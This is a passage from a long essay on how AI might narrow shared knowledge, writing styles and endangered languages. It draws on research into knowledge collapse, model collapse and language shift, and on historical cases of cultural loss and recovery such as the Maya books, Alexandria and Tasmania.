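His main result is that a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. For the 50% discount he gives 3.2 times, but the distances he reports work out to about 4.4.

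The size of the effect depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.75 standard deviations, the simulated AI leaves out more than two-fifths of the curve, but with a cut-off of two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. Real systems might fall anywhere in between. A chatbot that can search an archive may also help a curious user find rarer material than she would have found alone.

In the model, public knowledge keeps narrowing only when new generations mistake the narrowed range for the full one. Without generational turnover, it loses some of its tails of rare knowledge and then stabilizes. This part of the model best fits living culture, because a child who has never heard a dialect would not notice its absence.

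*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reaches a harsher result through a different mechanism. In its model, AI gives accurate advice but causes harm by reducing the effort people make. Good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances, and people usually acquire the two together. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who works out a rare bug because she wants her own system to run. If she also explains the solution on a public forum, the benefit goes mostly to others. If an AI agent fixes the bug for her, she avoids the work, but no explanation is posted to the forum.

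A simplified version of the model by Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, puts the mechanism in one equation:

*G*′ = (1 − *δ*)*G* + *λe*

*G* is the stock of general knowledge. Each period, a share *δ* of it goes out of date, and people's effort *e* adds *λe* to it. The stock holds steady when these two amounts are equal, which happens at *G* = *λe*/*δ*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *λ* and *δ* are both 0.05 and people start with an effort of 1, so the stock of general knowledge is also 1. If AI leads them to cut their effort to 0.6, the stock will drift down to 0.6. It may fall further, because general knowledge makes a person's own learning worthwhile. With less of it, people have less reason to make an effort, so they cut back again.

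Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people reduce their effort. In a profession with compulsory training, effort falls only a little and knowledge settles at a lower level. If effort falls steeply and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge falls to zero, and the AI's advice becomes useless too because nobody understands enough to apply it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore find that, past a certain point, a more accurate AI can leave people worse off. The policy they derive is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn, such as good public forums, always help in the model.

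Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends. They also think that people may put the effort they save into harder problems and share what they learn. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Each cohort chooses its effort once and then disappears, so the old never teach the young. That would be a serious omission in a model of living culture. A grandmother who teaches a song because she loves it does not stop when software improves, though she still needs a grandchild who is willing to listen.

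The best-known evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. That fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company wikis. A programming site is also very different from a song tradition, so the finding is only weak evidence about living culture.

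A related model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on cultural variety. It compares many local AI systems, each trained on data about its own area or topic, with a single global one. In the model, replacing the local systems with the global one worsens people's learning on at least one subject.

In simulations, relying on AI need not lead to decline. Rogers' paradox, from the study of cultural evolution, is that easy copying may leave a population no better off, because copiers do well only while others do the original learning. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues (2026) that adds an AI system to such a population. The paradox remained until people could learn for themselves after copying failed. The researchers also studied how reliance on AI might erode that ability.

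### When AI systems learn from AI output

*Model collapse* sounds similar but happens to AI systems, not to people. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. In an example that Peterson reproduces, the ninth generation responded to a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

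Rare material disappears first because samples are more likely to miss it. A dialect word that appears once in 10,000 sentences has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If the next model is trained only on a sample that lacks the word, it cannot pass the word on.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that collapse depends on discarding the old data. They compared two ways of training each generation, either on new data alone or on new data added to the old. In a simple mathematical case, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when the old data is replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its starting value when the data accumulates. Their experiments with models of text, images and molecules showed the same pattern. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that keeping 10% of the original data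 left only minor damage.

Developers who keep their human-written data can therefore avoid the worst of it. But this only protects what people have already written down. If speakers of a language stop producing anything new, a model can preserve their last decade of writing but will have nothing newer to learn from.

AI systems can also make what people write less varied without being retrained. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates systems that look up documents before answering, and finds that their answers become less varied when the systems wrote those documents. A journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes the article herself can add to this effect, because AI systems may later look up her article. Software that detects AI text would not flag it. Writers who all relied on Google's top results also made one another's work less varied, but AI makes such articles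 much cheaper to produce.

### Do people write more alike when AI helps them?

Most later work builds on the experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could get either one story idea or up to five from GPT-4. A separate group of 600 people then rated the stories. They judged those by writers with access to five ideas to be 8.1% more novel and 9% more useful than those by unaided writers, and the least creative writers gained most. Each writer therefore had a good reason to use the AI's ideas, but the stories written with them resembled one another more than those written without.

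In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short pieces on subjects such as a favourite food or festival, some with AI autocomplete and some without. The suggestions tended towards American culture, such as pizza and Christmas. An Indian writer who began to type the name of the actor Shah Rukh Khan might see "Shaquille O'Neal". Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning and wording, rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, mainly because the Indian writing moved towards American styles.

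A writer who dislikes one model's suggestions may not get very different ones by switching to another. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 real requests that had no single right answer and compared the responses of more than 70 language models. In one test, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Different companies had built the models, so competition had not produced much variety.

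How people use AI makes a large difference, though. In a preregistered experiment on metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that variety was lost mainly when people used AI to come up with ideas. When people came up with the ideas themselves and used AI for other parts of the work, groups of writers from different language backgrounds kept their advantage in variety. The study also suggests that people writing in a second language could preserve more of that variety by working with AI in their native language, but it treats this comparison as exploratory.

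At least one large experiment found the opposite effect. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) asked more than 800 people from over 40 countries to think of new uses for everyday objects after seeing example ideas, some from other people and some from ChatGPT. High exposure to AI ideas increased the variety of the group's ideas as a whole and left individual creativity unchanged. Participants read the AI ideas as examples and then had to think of their own, whereas the writers in Doshi and Hauser's study could build directly on the ideas they received.

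In these experiments, people spend minutes writing eight-sentence stories or listing uses for a brick, so the results reveal little about how a literature would change over thirty years. People may also be starting to use AI in ways that few experiments have tested. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that most research has AI assist a person who stays in charge, but AI increasingly does most of the writing while a person contributes at one stage.

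*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that homogeneous output does little harm by itself, but becomes dangerous when a few AI systems are the main way people get knowledge. Office emails written in the same tone take nothing from anyone's culture, but if children's stories in India shift towards Christmas and pizza for a generation, fewer people may be able to tell the old ones.

### How a language stops

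Languages are the part of living culture with good figures. The 2025 edition of *Ethnologue*, a catalogue of languages, counted 7,159 living languages and classed about 44% as endangered. The total depends on how linguists distinguish languages from dialects, but most estimates are close to 7,000.

Languages usually die out because parents stop using them with their children, and rarely because their speakers die suddenly. *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003), by a group of experts convened by UNESCO, grades this decline by which generations still speak the language. A language is "definitively endangered" when children no longer learn it at home as their mother tongue. It is severely endangered when only grandparents and older people speak it, though parents may still understand it. It is critically endangered when the youngest speakers are of the great-grandparents' generation, and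 they often remember only part of it. Linguists can make extensive recordings at every stage. Later learners may be able to revive the language from these records, but by then the line of native speakers has ended.

The anthropologist Don Kulick watched a language fade in Gapun, a village in Papua New Guinea, and described it in *Language Shift and Cultural Reproduction* (1992). Fewer than a hundred people spoke the village's language, Tayap, and by the late 1980s no child under ten was actively using it. Parents had fallen into the habit of speaking Tok Pisin, the national lingua franca, to small children, though nobody had forbidden Tayap and the parents had not decided to give it up. When the children answered in Tok Pisin, the parents blamed them for being stubborn.

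Bromham and colleagues published the most detailed forecast so far in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2022). They compared 6,511 languages on 51 factors, including numbers of speakers, schooling, roads, climate and government policy. They projected from the present pattern of endangerment that, without intervention, the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, to at least one language a month, and that about 1,500 languages could fall out of use by the end of the century.

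Contact with neighbouring languages was not in itself a danger in their results. Languages were at more risk where roads were denser, perhaps because roads draw people to towns where they need a more widely spoken language. The risk was also higher where people spent more years at school. Schools often teach in a national language, and children may start speaking it at home.

### What AI adds

AI could weaken small languages much as schools and roads have. A child whose AI tutor is excellent in Spanish but poor in Quechua has one more reason to use Spanish, and so does her father if the assistant on his phone works only in Spanish. This is a conjecture by analogy with the findings of Bromham and colleagues, who did not study AI.

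The gap in coverage is well documented, at least for the years before the latest models. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi et al., 2020) sorted nearly 2,500 languages by the data available for building language technology. It put 88% of them in the lowest class, which had almost no data, and only seven in the highest.

Poor machine translation can make matters worse by filling the web with bad examples. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson and colleagues gathered sentences that appear online in more than one language and found that 57% of them appeared in at least three, usually in low-quality text that looked machine-translated. In languages with little other writing online, such text made up a large share of everything they found. Developers who use web pages to train a model for one of these languages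 may be training it on an earlier model's mistakes.

Something similar happened to the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, as Jacob Judah describes in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025). Kenneth Wehr, a German volunteer who had taken over the site and learned Greenlandic, found that people who did not speak the language had written nearly all of its roughly 1,500 articles. Many had used machine translation. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Wehr deleted most of the content and asked for the site to be closed. In 2025 the Wikimedia committee responsible for language editions agreed, noting that AI tools had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

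People can do the same damage without AI. In 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia in misspelled English. This took him years, but a volunteer with a translation tool can produce as much in a few weeks.

In this case AI harmed the written record, but the language itself has survived the website's closure. Greenlandic is the official language of Greenland, with more than 50,000 speakers, and children still grow up with it.

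### AI tools that speakers want

Some communities have used AI to support their own languages. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to read sentences aloud for a speech-recognition system. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. The broadcaster reports that the resulting system transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy, and the transcripts can help people learn from decades of recorded interviews with older native speakers. Te Hiku also kept control of the recordings so that outside companies could not build products from them without the community's consent.

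Coverage has also grown quickly, so the figures from 2020 understate what developers can do now. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a set of speech-recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no such system had covered before. That is still less than a quarter of the world's languages, and transcribing a language is easier than holding a good conversation in it.

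These tools mostly help people who already want to use the language. A Māori teacher with searchable recordings can prepare better lessons, and a learner can check her pronunciation at any hour. There is much less evidence that they persuade parents to speak a language to their babies, and Gapun shows how easily parents can stop doing so even when they have nothing against the language.

### How much of the loss would be AI's doing?

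Bromham and colleagues published their forecast online almost a year before ChatGPT appeared and did not include AI among their factors. The 1,500 languages in their forecast are therefore a rough baseline for what the world might lose even without AI. AI is responsible only for raising or lowering that number, or for making a loss happen sooner.

Many stories about AI and culture confuse the effects of AI with those of earlier technologies or with declines that were already under way. Young Marubo people reportedly stopped learning body painting after satellite internet arrived, but they encountered social media and video before chatbots. A language whose youngest speakers are now seventy was declining long before social media or chatbots existed. If people stop speaking it in 2040, AI will have had little to do with that, although a good AI language tutor might have kept it in use a little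 longer.

A clearer sign of AI's influence would be a decline in languages that had looked safe, such as Icelandic, which has schools, a state and several hundred thousand speakers. If Icelandic children began speaking English among themselves mainly because their AI tutors, games and companions used it, the usual causes of endangerment would not explain the change. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from that of English-language television and conventional video games, which reached those children first. They could compare communities that have good AI tools in their own language with similar communities that do not.

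Such comparisons cannot yet show much about whether parents are passing their languages on to their children. The oldest children born since ChatGPT's release are not quite four. Most children born since then are still learning to talk from the people around them. It will be twenty years or more before anyone knows which language they speak to their own children.

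## What do past losses show about recovery?

Nobody can yet observe what AI does to a culture over several generations. But people have lost libraries, scripts, skills and languages many times, and historians can follow what happened for decades or centuries afterwards. These cases give some idea of how much of a culture can disappear while its people survive, and what it takes to recover any of it.

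### Two book burnings

In July 1562 the Franciscan friar Diego de Landa burned Maya books at Maní, in Yucatán, because he thought they held nothing but superstition and the devil's lies. Popular accounts often put the number at 27, though the evidence is thin. Only four Maya books from before the Spanish conquest survive. Nobody knows how many once existed, but the Maya had been writing for more than 1,500 years, so four must be a tiny part of what they produced.

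The four surviving Maya books deal mainly with astronomy, the calendar and ritual. Maya scribes may also have written books of history or poetry, but no originals survive. Thousands of inscriptions remain on stone and pottery, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today. In the 1550s, K'iche' Maya nobles in Guatemala used Latin letters to write down their creation story and the history of their rulers. The *Popol Vuh* exists because people who knew the old stories were still alive to record them.

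China's most famous book burning probably destroyed a smaller share. In 213 BC the First Emperor ordered his subjects to hand in the histories of the states he had conquered, along with private copies of the *Songs*, the *Documents* and the works of the philosophical schools. The order spared books on medicine, divination and farming, and court scholars could keep their copies. The main account comes from the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later under the Han dynasty, which had replaced the emperor's Qin dynasty and had reason to make it look barbarous. Many modern historians doubt that the burning was as thorough as it is in legend. Rebels who set fire to the capital's palaces in 206 BC may have done more damage, because the court kept its copies there.

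According to Sima Qian, the *Songs* and the *Documents* reappeared because many families had hidden them, but the histories of the conquered states existed only in official archives and were lost. One of these chronicles turned up in about AD 280, when robbers broke into a tomb. Later generations lost it again, except for quotations in other books.

The gaps also created an opportunity for forgers. In the early fourth century AD an official presented the court with chapters of the *Documents* that had supposedly survived the burning. Most scholars accepted them, and students memorised them for centuries. Some readers grew suspicious, but the scholar Yan Ruoqu did not assemble the evidence that convinced most of his successors that the chapters were fakes until the late seventeenth century. He could compare them with older books that quoted the genuine text. Scholars eventually exposed the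 forgery, but this took more than 1,300 years and depended on sources that the forger could not alter.

### The story of Alexandria

Egypt's Greek kings founded the Library of Alexandria in the third century BC. In the popular story, a single fire destroyed the library and most of the ancient world's learning with it. People who tell the story variously blame Julius Caesar, a Christian mob or an Arab conqueror.

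National Geographic's *What Really Destroyed the Library of Alexandria?* reports that each accusation of destroying the library dates from about a century or more after the supposed event. Plutarch blamed Caesar 150 years later, and as others retold the story, the reported loss grew from 40,000 books to the whole library. Bagnall (2002), in *Alexandria*, suggested that the library was instead lost to a "slow fire" of neglect and disuse. Papyrus wears out, so a library that stops replacing its scrolls will lose them even if none of them burn.

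The Library of Alexandria didn't hold the only copies of its books. One lost work of Aristotle resurfaced on a papyrus from Hermopolis, about 400 km away. The classics blog Kiwi Hellenist (2022) points out that someone had made this copy cheaply, on papyrus already used for farm records, and surely hadn't travelled to Alexandria to do it. Egypt had a thriving book trade and libraries throughout the country.

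Much Greek literature is still lost. Sophocles wrote about 120 plays, and seven survive complete. Teachers and readers in later centuries kept asking for the same few plays, so copyists had little reason to reproduce the others, and the old copies wore out.

### Sarajevo and Rio de Janeiro

In August 1992, Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo shelled Bosnia's National and University Library and set it on fire. Librarians and volunteers carried books out under fire, but about 90% of the library's roughly 1.5 million volumes are usually estimated to have burned. Many of the printed books existed elsewhere, and other libraries could donate replacements, but the manuscripts and local periodicals were much harder to replace.

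Shelling had already destroyed Sarajevo's Oriental Institute that May, along with more than 5,000 manuscripts in Arabic, Persian, Turkish and other languages, many of them unique. Scholars abroad later started a project to track down photocopies and microfilms that visiting researchers had taken home, and they recovered copies of a small part of the collection. The shelled library building was restored and reopened in 2014, but unique manuscripts that nobody had photographed cannot be recovered.

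Brazil's National Museum in Rio de Janeiro burned on 2 September 2018. It held about 20 million items, from fossils to feather headdresses, and early estimates put the loss at around 90%. Staff later dug many objects out of the rubble, including most of the skull of Luzia, one of the oldest known human skeletons in the Americas.

The museum also kept recordings of Indigenous languages, some of which nobody speaks any more. While a community still speaks its language, a linguist can record a new tape to replace a burned one, but once the last speaker has died, the loss of an uncopied tape is permanent. A society that lets a practice lapse because it has good records is therefore relying on those records alone.

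Some replacements for the burned objects have come from abroad. In 2024 Denmark's National Museum gave Brazil an original Tupinambá cloak of red feathers that had been in Copenhagen for more than three centuries.

### Counting books that nobody has seen

For most of these cases, historians can only guess at the original total. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimated it for medieval tales of knights and heroes, such as the romances about King Arthur, using a method ecologists developed to work out how many species a survey has missed.

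Each story counts as a species, and each surviving manuscript of it counts as a sighting. An ecologist who sees many species exactly once and few exactly twice has probably missed a lot of others. The method, called Chao1, turns this into a formula. If *f*₁ is the number of works that survive in one manuscript and *f*₂ the number that survive in two, the number of works missing altogether is at least about

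*f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

In the six literatures that Kestemont and colleagues studied, 799 works are known. Of these, 326 survive in one manuscript and 143 in two, which gives an estimate of about 372 missing works. There were therefore originally about 1,170 works, of which 68.3% survive (95% confidence interval 63.2% to 73.5%).

A much smaller share of the manuscripts survived. An extension of the method suggests that there were once about 40,600, of which 3,648 (9.0%) remain.

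A work disappears only when every copy of it does, so works survive at a much higher rate than manuscripts. If each manuscript had a 9% chance of surviving, independently of the others, a story in ten copies would have a 61% chance of surviving in at least one of them.

The estimates imply an average of about 35 manuscripts per work. By the same calculation, if every work had had 35 copies, about 96% of the works would have survived, not 68%. Some stories must therefore have had hundreds of copies while others had two or three. Kestemont and colleagues use the term *evenness* for how equally copies are spread across works, and they argue that historians who concentrate on library fires tend to overlook it.

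| Language | Works surviving | Manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|
| English | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| Dutch | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| French | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Icelandic | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| German | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Irish | 81.0% | 19.2% |

French literature was large, but many of its works existed in only a few copies, so it was more vulnerable to loss than its size suggests. Irish and Icelandic scribes spread their copying more evenly across works. Manuscripts from most of the literatures also ended up in libraries across many countries, but those in Old and Middle English did not travel far.

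The survival rates are probably a little too high. Chao1 gives a minimum for the number of missing works, so the true loss may be larger. A work also counts as surviving even if only a scrap remains, and bookbinders cut up many manuscripts to strengthen spines. One piece of a collection of Norse tales survives because someone used it to stiffen a bishop's mitre. But a few of the missing works may be uncatalogued in a library.

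The result is mildly reassuring about records, since two-thirds of the stories survived the loss of more than nine-tenths of the manuscripts. But the manuscripts were kept in different buildings, so fires or bookbinders destroyed them one at a time. Digital copies that depend on the same provider or software lack that protection. And if readers' attention narrows to a few popular works, obscure works can become less safe even as the number of copies overall grows.

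### How a skill can lapse

People can lose an ability as basic as writing, as happened in Greece. Scribes in the Mycenaean palaces kept accounts in Linear B until about 1200 BC, when the palaces burned and their economy collapsed. For roughly four centuries afterward, people on the Greek mainland apparently wrote nothing. They went on speaking Greek, but few had ever known how to write it. Judging by the handwriting, Knossos had perhaps a hundred scribes and Pylos a few dozen. With the palaces gone, the scribes had little reason to train successors.

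*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) proposes a general explanation of how a small pool of learners can lose a skill, using Tasmania as its case. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items, while people across the strait had almost all of these plus hundreds of others, such as boomerangs, nets and barbed spears. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappear from the record.

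In Henrich's model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person around. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The average change in skill per generation is

Δ*z̄* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and *β* is how much the copies vary. *N* is the number of people learning from one another. More learners means a better chance that someone matches or beats the master. Setting the change to zero gives the critical number of learners, below which the skill declines:

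*N*\* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

The threshold rises steeply with difficulty, from about 620 learners for a skill with *α*/*β* = 7 to about 1,670 at 8 and about 4,550 at 9. These ratios are illustrative, since Henrich did not measure them for real skills. He started from the archaeologist Rhys Jones's estimate that Tasmania had about 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. He then left out children and the old, assumed that men and women learned different skills, and got a pool of about 800 learners. A pool of that size could keep or even improve an easy skill while losing a hard one, which would explain why the Tasmanians' stone tools became finer as their bone tools disappeared.

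A rival explanation is that the Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools in their climate. Henrich replies that foragers in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, used nets, bows and barbed spears to hunt similar animals.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both Henrich's model and its application to Tasmania. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by snapping a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Long after they stopped making them, Tasmanians were still weaving baskets, building seaworthy bark canoes and performing a large repertoire of songs and dances, all of which are harder to learn. If that is right, the loss doesn't fit Henrich's theory, which predicts that harder skills are lost first. The Tasmanians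 may never have had many of the other items on his list of losses.

Critics question the model's assumptions about who copies whom. In small societies, children seem to learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had shown that his threshold stays the same if people sometimes copy a parent and otherwise copy the best practitioner. But Vaesen and colleagues found no link between population size and skill in simulations where children learn only from a parent. The model also leaves out that people can respond to a decline by practising more.

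The wider evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one other possible cause of cultural complexity, and only two supported the prediction. But Mark Collard, one of the critics, had earlier found supporting evidence in 40 farming and herding societies (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*). Vaesen had also concluded that Henrich's model "largely withstands" his robustness tests (2012, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*). Henrich, Boyd and colleagues accused the critics of misunderstanding the work and ignoring much of the evidence (2016, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*), and the critics replied in the same journal. The Tasmanian case looks too uncertain to be strong evidence, but the model still describes one way a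 skill could decline.

*N* is the number of people who learn from one another, not the population of a country. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) examines how this number depends on how people learn, the links between groups and the shape of social networks. Contact between groups can partly make up for small numbers. In the simulations of *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023), scattered camps that exchanged ideas kept complex culture even at low population densities.

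So a skill could be lost in a country of fifty million people if only a few hundred of them learned it from one another. A craft with *α*/*β* = 8 would decline in a pool of 500 learners, however many other people lived nearby. Henrich did not discuss AI, but his reasoning can be extended to it. If most would-be violin makers asked an AI system to design their instruments instead of studying with a master, they would drop out of the pool. But if the AI taught them well, *α* would fall, and a smaller pool would be enough to sustain the craft. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people use AI to learn the skill or to avoid learning it.

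More contact doesn't always help, either. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues had 543 students make paper planes in chains of eight "generations". Flight distance increased by 1.21 metres over the chain when each student saw one earlier plane, but did not reliably increase when students saw two or four, perhaps because they could not keep track of so many designs. Students saw the planes only briefly, so the experiment is weak evidence about long apprenticeships. Some other experiments have found that larger groups do better.

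### Bringing back texts, scripts and languages

A text written on durable material can sometimes be recovered long after it is lost. The *Epic of Gilgamesh* was lost for about two thousand years, until nineteenth-century excavators dug up clay tablets at Nineveh and scholars learned to read them. Parts of the poem are still missing.

A recovered text is no use if nobody can read it. The last known hieroglyphic inscription in Egypt dates from AD 394, and Jean-François Champollion deciphered the script in 1822. He had the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Egyptian and Greek, and he knew Coptic, a late form of Egyptian that survived in church services. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B in 1952, more than three thousand years after the palaces burned, and found that the language was Greek. In the same year Yuri Knorozov published the key to Maya writing, helped by living Mayan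 languages and by a garbled "alphabet" that Landa, the friar who burned the books, had recorded from a Maya informant.

All three decipherers could connect their script to a language that somebody still knew. Nobody has managed this with Linear A, and its surviving texts are few and short. Rongorongo, the script of Rapa Nui (Easter Island), is also undeciphered, and only about two dozen inscribed wooden objects remain. Peruvian slave raids in the 1860s and the epidemics that followed killed most of the islanders, probably including anyone who could have explained the signs.

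Hebrew is the most successful case of language revival. It stopped being an everyday mother tongue in about AD 200, but Jews continued to pray, study and write letters in it. In the 1880s Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a journalist who had moved to Jerusalem, raised his son to speak only Hebrew. Schools and new settlements then adopted Hebrew, partly because Jewish immigrants from different countries needed a common language. About nine million people speak it today. Teachers did not have to reconstruct the language from scratch, because Jews had never stopped reading and writing it.

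Wampanoag, an Indigenous language of Massachusetts, lost its last fluent speakers in the nineteenth century. In 1993 Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe, helped start a project to revive it, and she later studied linguistics at MIT. She and her colleagues worked from a Bible that missionaries and Native translators had printed in 1663, and from deeds and letters that Wampanoag people had written. When the documents lacked a word, the team could often work it out from related languages. Baird's daughter became the first native speaker in more than a century. The community of speakers is still small, and no document records exactly how seventeenth-century speakers sounded.

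### Getting the same thing back, or something as good

"Recovery" can mean regaining the lost thing itself, as when excavators find a missing poem, or creating new culture of similar worth. After losing Linear B, the Greeks adapted the alphabet of their Phoenician neighbours in about 800 BC, and it was far easier to learn than the old script. Scribes had used Linear B mostly to list sheep, oil and bronze, but the Greeks used the alphabet to write down the *Iliad*. They therefore had a written culture as good as the one they had lost some 2,700 years before Linear B was deciphered in 1952.

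Language revival falls somewhere in between. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that modern Hebrew is a hybrid with a good deal of Yiddish in it, and he prefers to call it "Israeli". Even if he is right, its speakers have a language of their own and can learn to read the Bible in the original without great difficulty. But a new language or literature can't replace what was in the burned Maya books, including what they could have shown about how Maya astronomers thought.

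People can regain a lost text only if a copy survives or enough evidence remains to reconstruct it, whereas creating something as good requires living people with the skill, time and desire to make things. Past disasters usually left some of these people alive and working. If AI systems had taken over most writing, composing and teaching, people might have lost much of their ability to replace missing works, even if the archives were well preserved.

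### What a worldwide loss would lack

Every past loss was local, so there was nearly always an outside source to recover from. Greeks borrowed letters from Phoenicians, who had never stopped writing. If the Tasmanians did forget how to make certain tools, people 200 km to the north still made them. Europeans shipped Maya books and Brazilian cloaks, some of which they had simply taken, across the Atlantic. The distance protected these objects from fire, though that was not why Europeans shipped them.

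A failure in software that every major archive used, or a shift to the same few AI systems in every country, would leave fewer places untouched than past losses did. Paper records, inscriptions and communities that made little use of the systems would still remain, and might be enough to start a recovery. But nobody can estimate the odds from the historical cases, because none of them involved neighbouring places losing the same thing at the same time.

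The known cases also make recovery look easier than it is. Historians can write about a lost book only if somebody quoted it, listed it or left a piece of it in a binding. If all of a people's songs and stories disappeared without a trace, nobody now would know there was anything to recover.

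## Why would the loss be bad if nobody died?

If a singing tradition disappears without a trace, nobody is left to complain about the loss. If the last singers' great-grandchildren are healthy, busy and fond of other music, we need an argument to show that anything bad has happened to them or to anyone else.

Philosophers have given several reasons to think the end of a culture would be bad. Most were writing about human extinction, in which people and culture end together, so applying their arguments to cultural loss alone is an inference. Some of the arguments are weaker if the people survive, and others are stronger.

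### Harm to people's lives

The simplest argument is about welfare, which is how well people's lives go for them:

1. An event is bad only to the extent that it makes people's lives go worse than they would otherwise have gone.
2. Art, languages, records and shared memory make people's lives go better.
3. So losing them is bad to the extent that nothing equally good for people takes their place.

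The second premise is hard to deny. People enjoy songs and stories, and many of them understand who they are partly through a language or a shared past. Records can also save lives. In the Japanese village of Aneyoshi, a stone from the 1930s warns people not to build houses below it, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of it. If somebody had secretly moved the stone downhill, the villagers would have trusted it just as much and could have built houses within the tsunami's reach.

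If only welfare counts, a loss is worse when people relied more on what they lost. Burning a Picasso harms them little if good photographs survive. Deleting a land register harms them more, even if most owners remember where their boundaries run. When a language dies out, its last speakers suffer most, such as a woman whose grandchildren can't follow her stories. Her loss is serious, but it ends with her death, and after that the only harm is whatever later people miss out on.

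People born after the loss may miss out on very little. Suppose that by 2080 AI systems write songs that people enjoy as much as their great-grandparents enjoyed the old ones. If enjoyment is all that matters in a life, those people have lost nothing. The same goes for people who believe a false history, as long as it comforts them and they never make a bad decision because of it.

Someone who finds that hard to accept can hold that a good life involves more than enjoyment. If getting what you want makes your life better, a man who wants his language to survive is worse off when it dies, even if he never finds out. On this view, his grandson, who never cared about the language, is no worse off. If knowledge is itself part of a good life, everyone who believes the false history is worse off, however content they are.

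The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a well-known argument that enjoyment isn't all that matters. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and he expected most of them to refuse to plug in for life. But when the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, many chose to stay. Readers of a falsified historical record are in the same position as De Brigard's students, since accepting the truth would mean giving up a past they already believe in.

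The welfare argument has another difficulty over long periods. A change of language affects who meets whom, and so which children they have. Two centuries later, almost everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without the loss, so they could not say it made them worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. One can still say that other people could have lived better lives in their place, but then the loss harmed no particular person.

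### Things worth keeping for their own sake

Many people would regard the burned Picasso as a greater loss than its effect on welfare suggests. Fanciullo observes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists have recently based reasons against extinction partly on values other than the welfare of future people. For works of art, the most relevant of these is final value, which a thing has for its own sake, apart from its usefulness to anyone.

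The political philosopher G. A. Cohen was a socialist, but he thought conservatives were right about one thing. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some existing things have final value.
2. Someone who would happily swap such a thing for a slightly better one treats it as a mere container for value.
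3. That is a mistake, because the thing itself deserves care.
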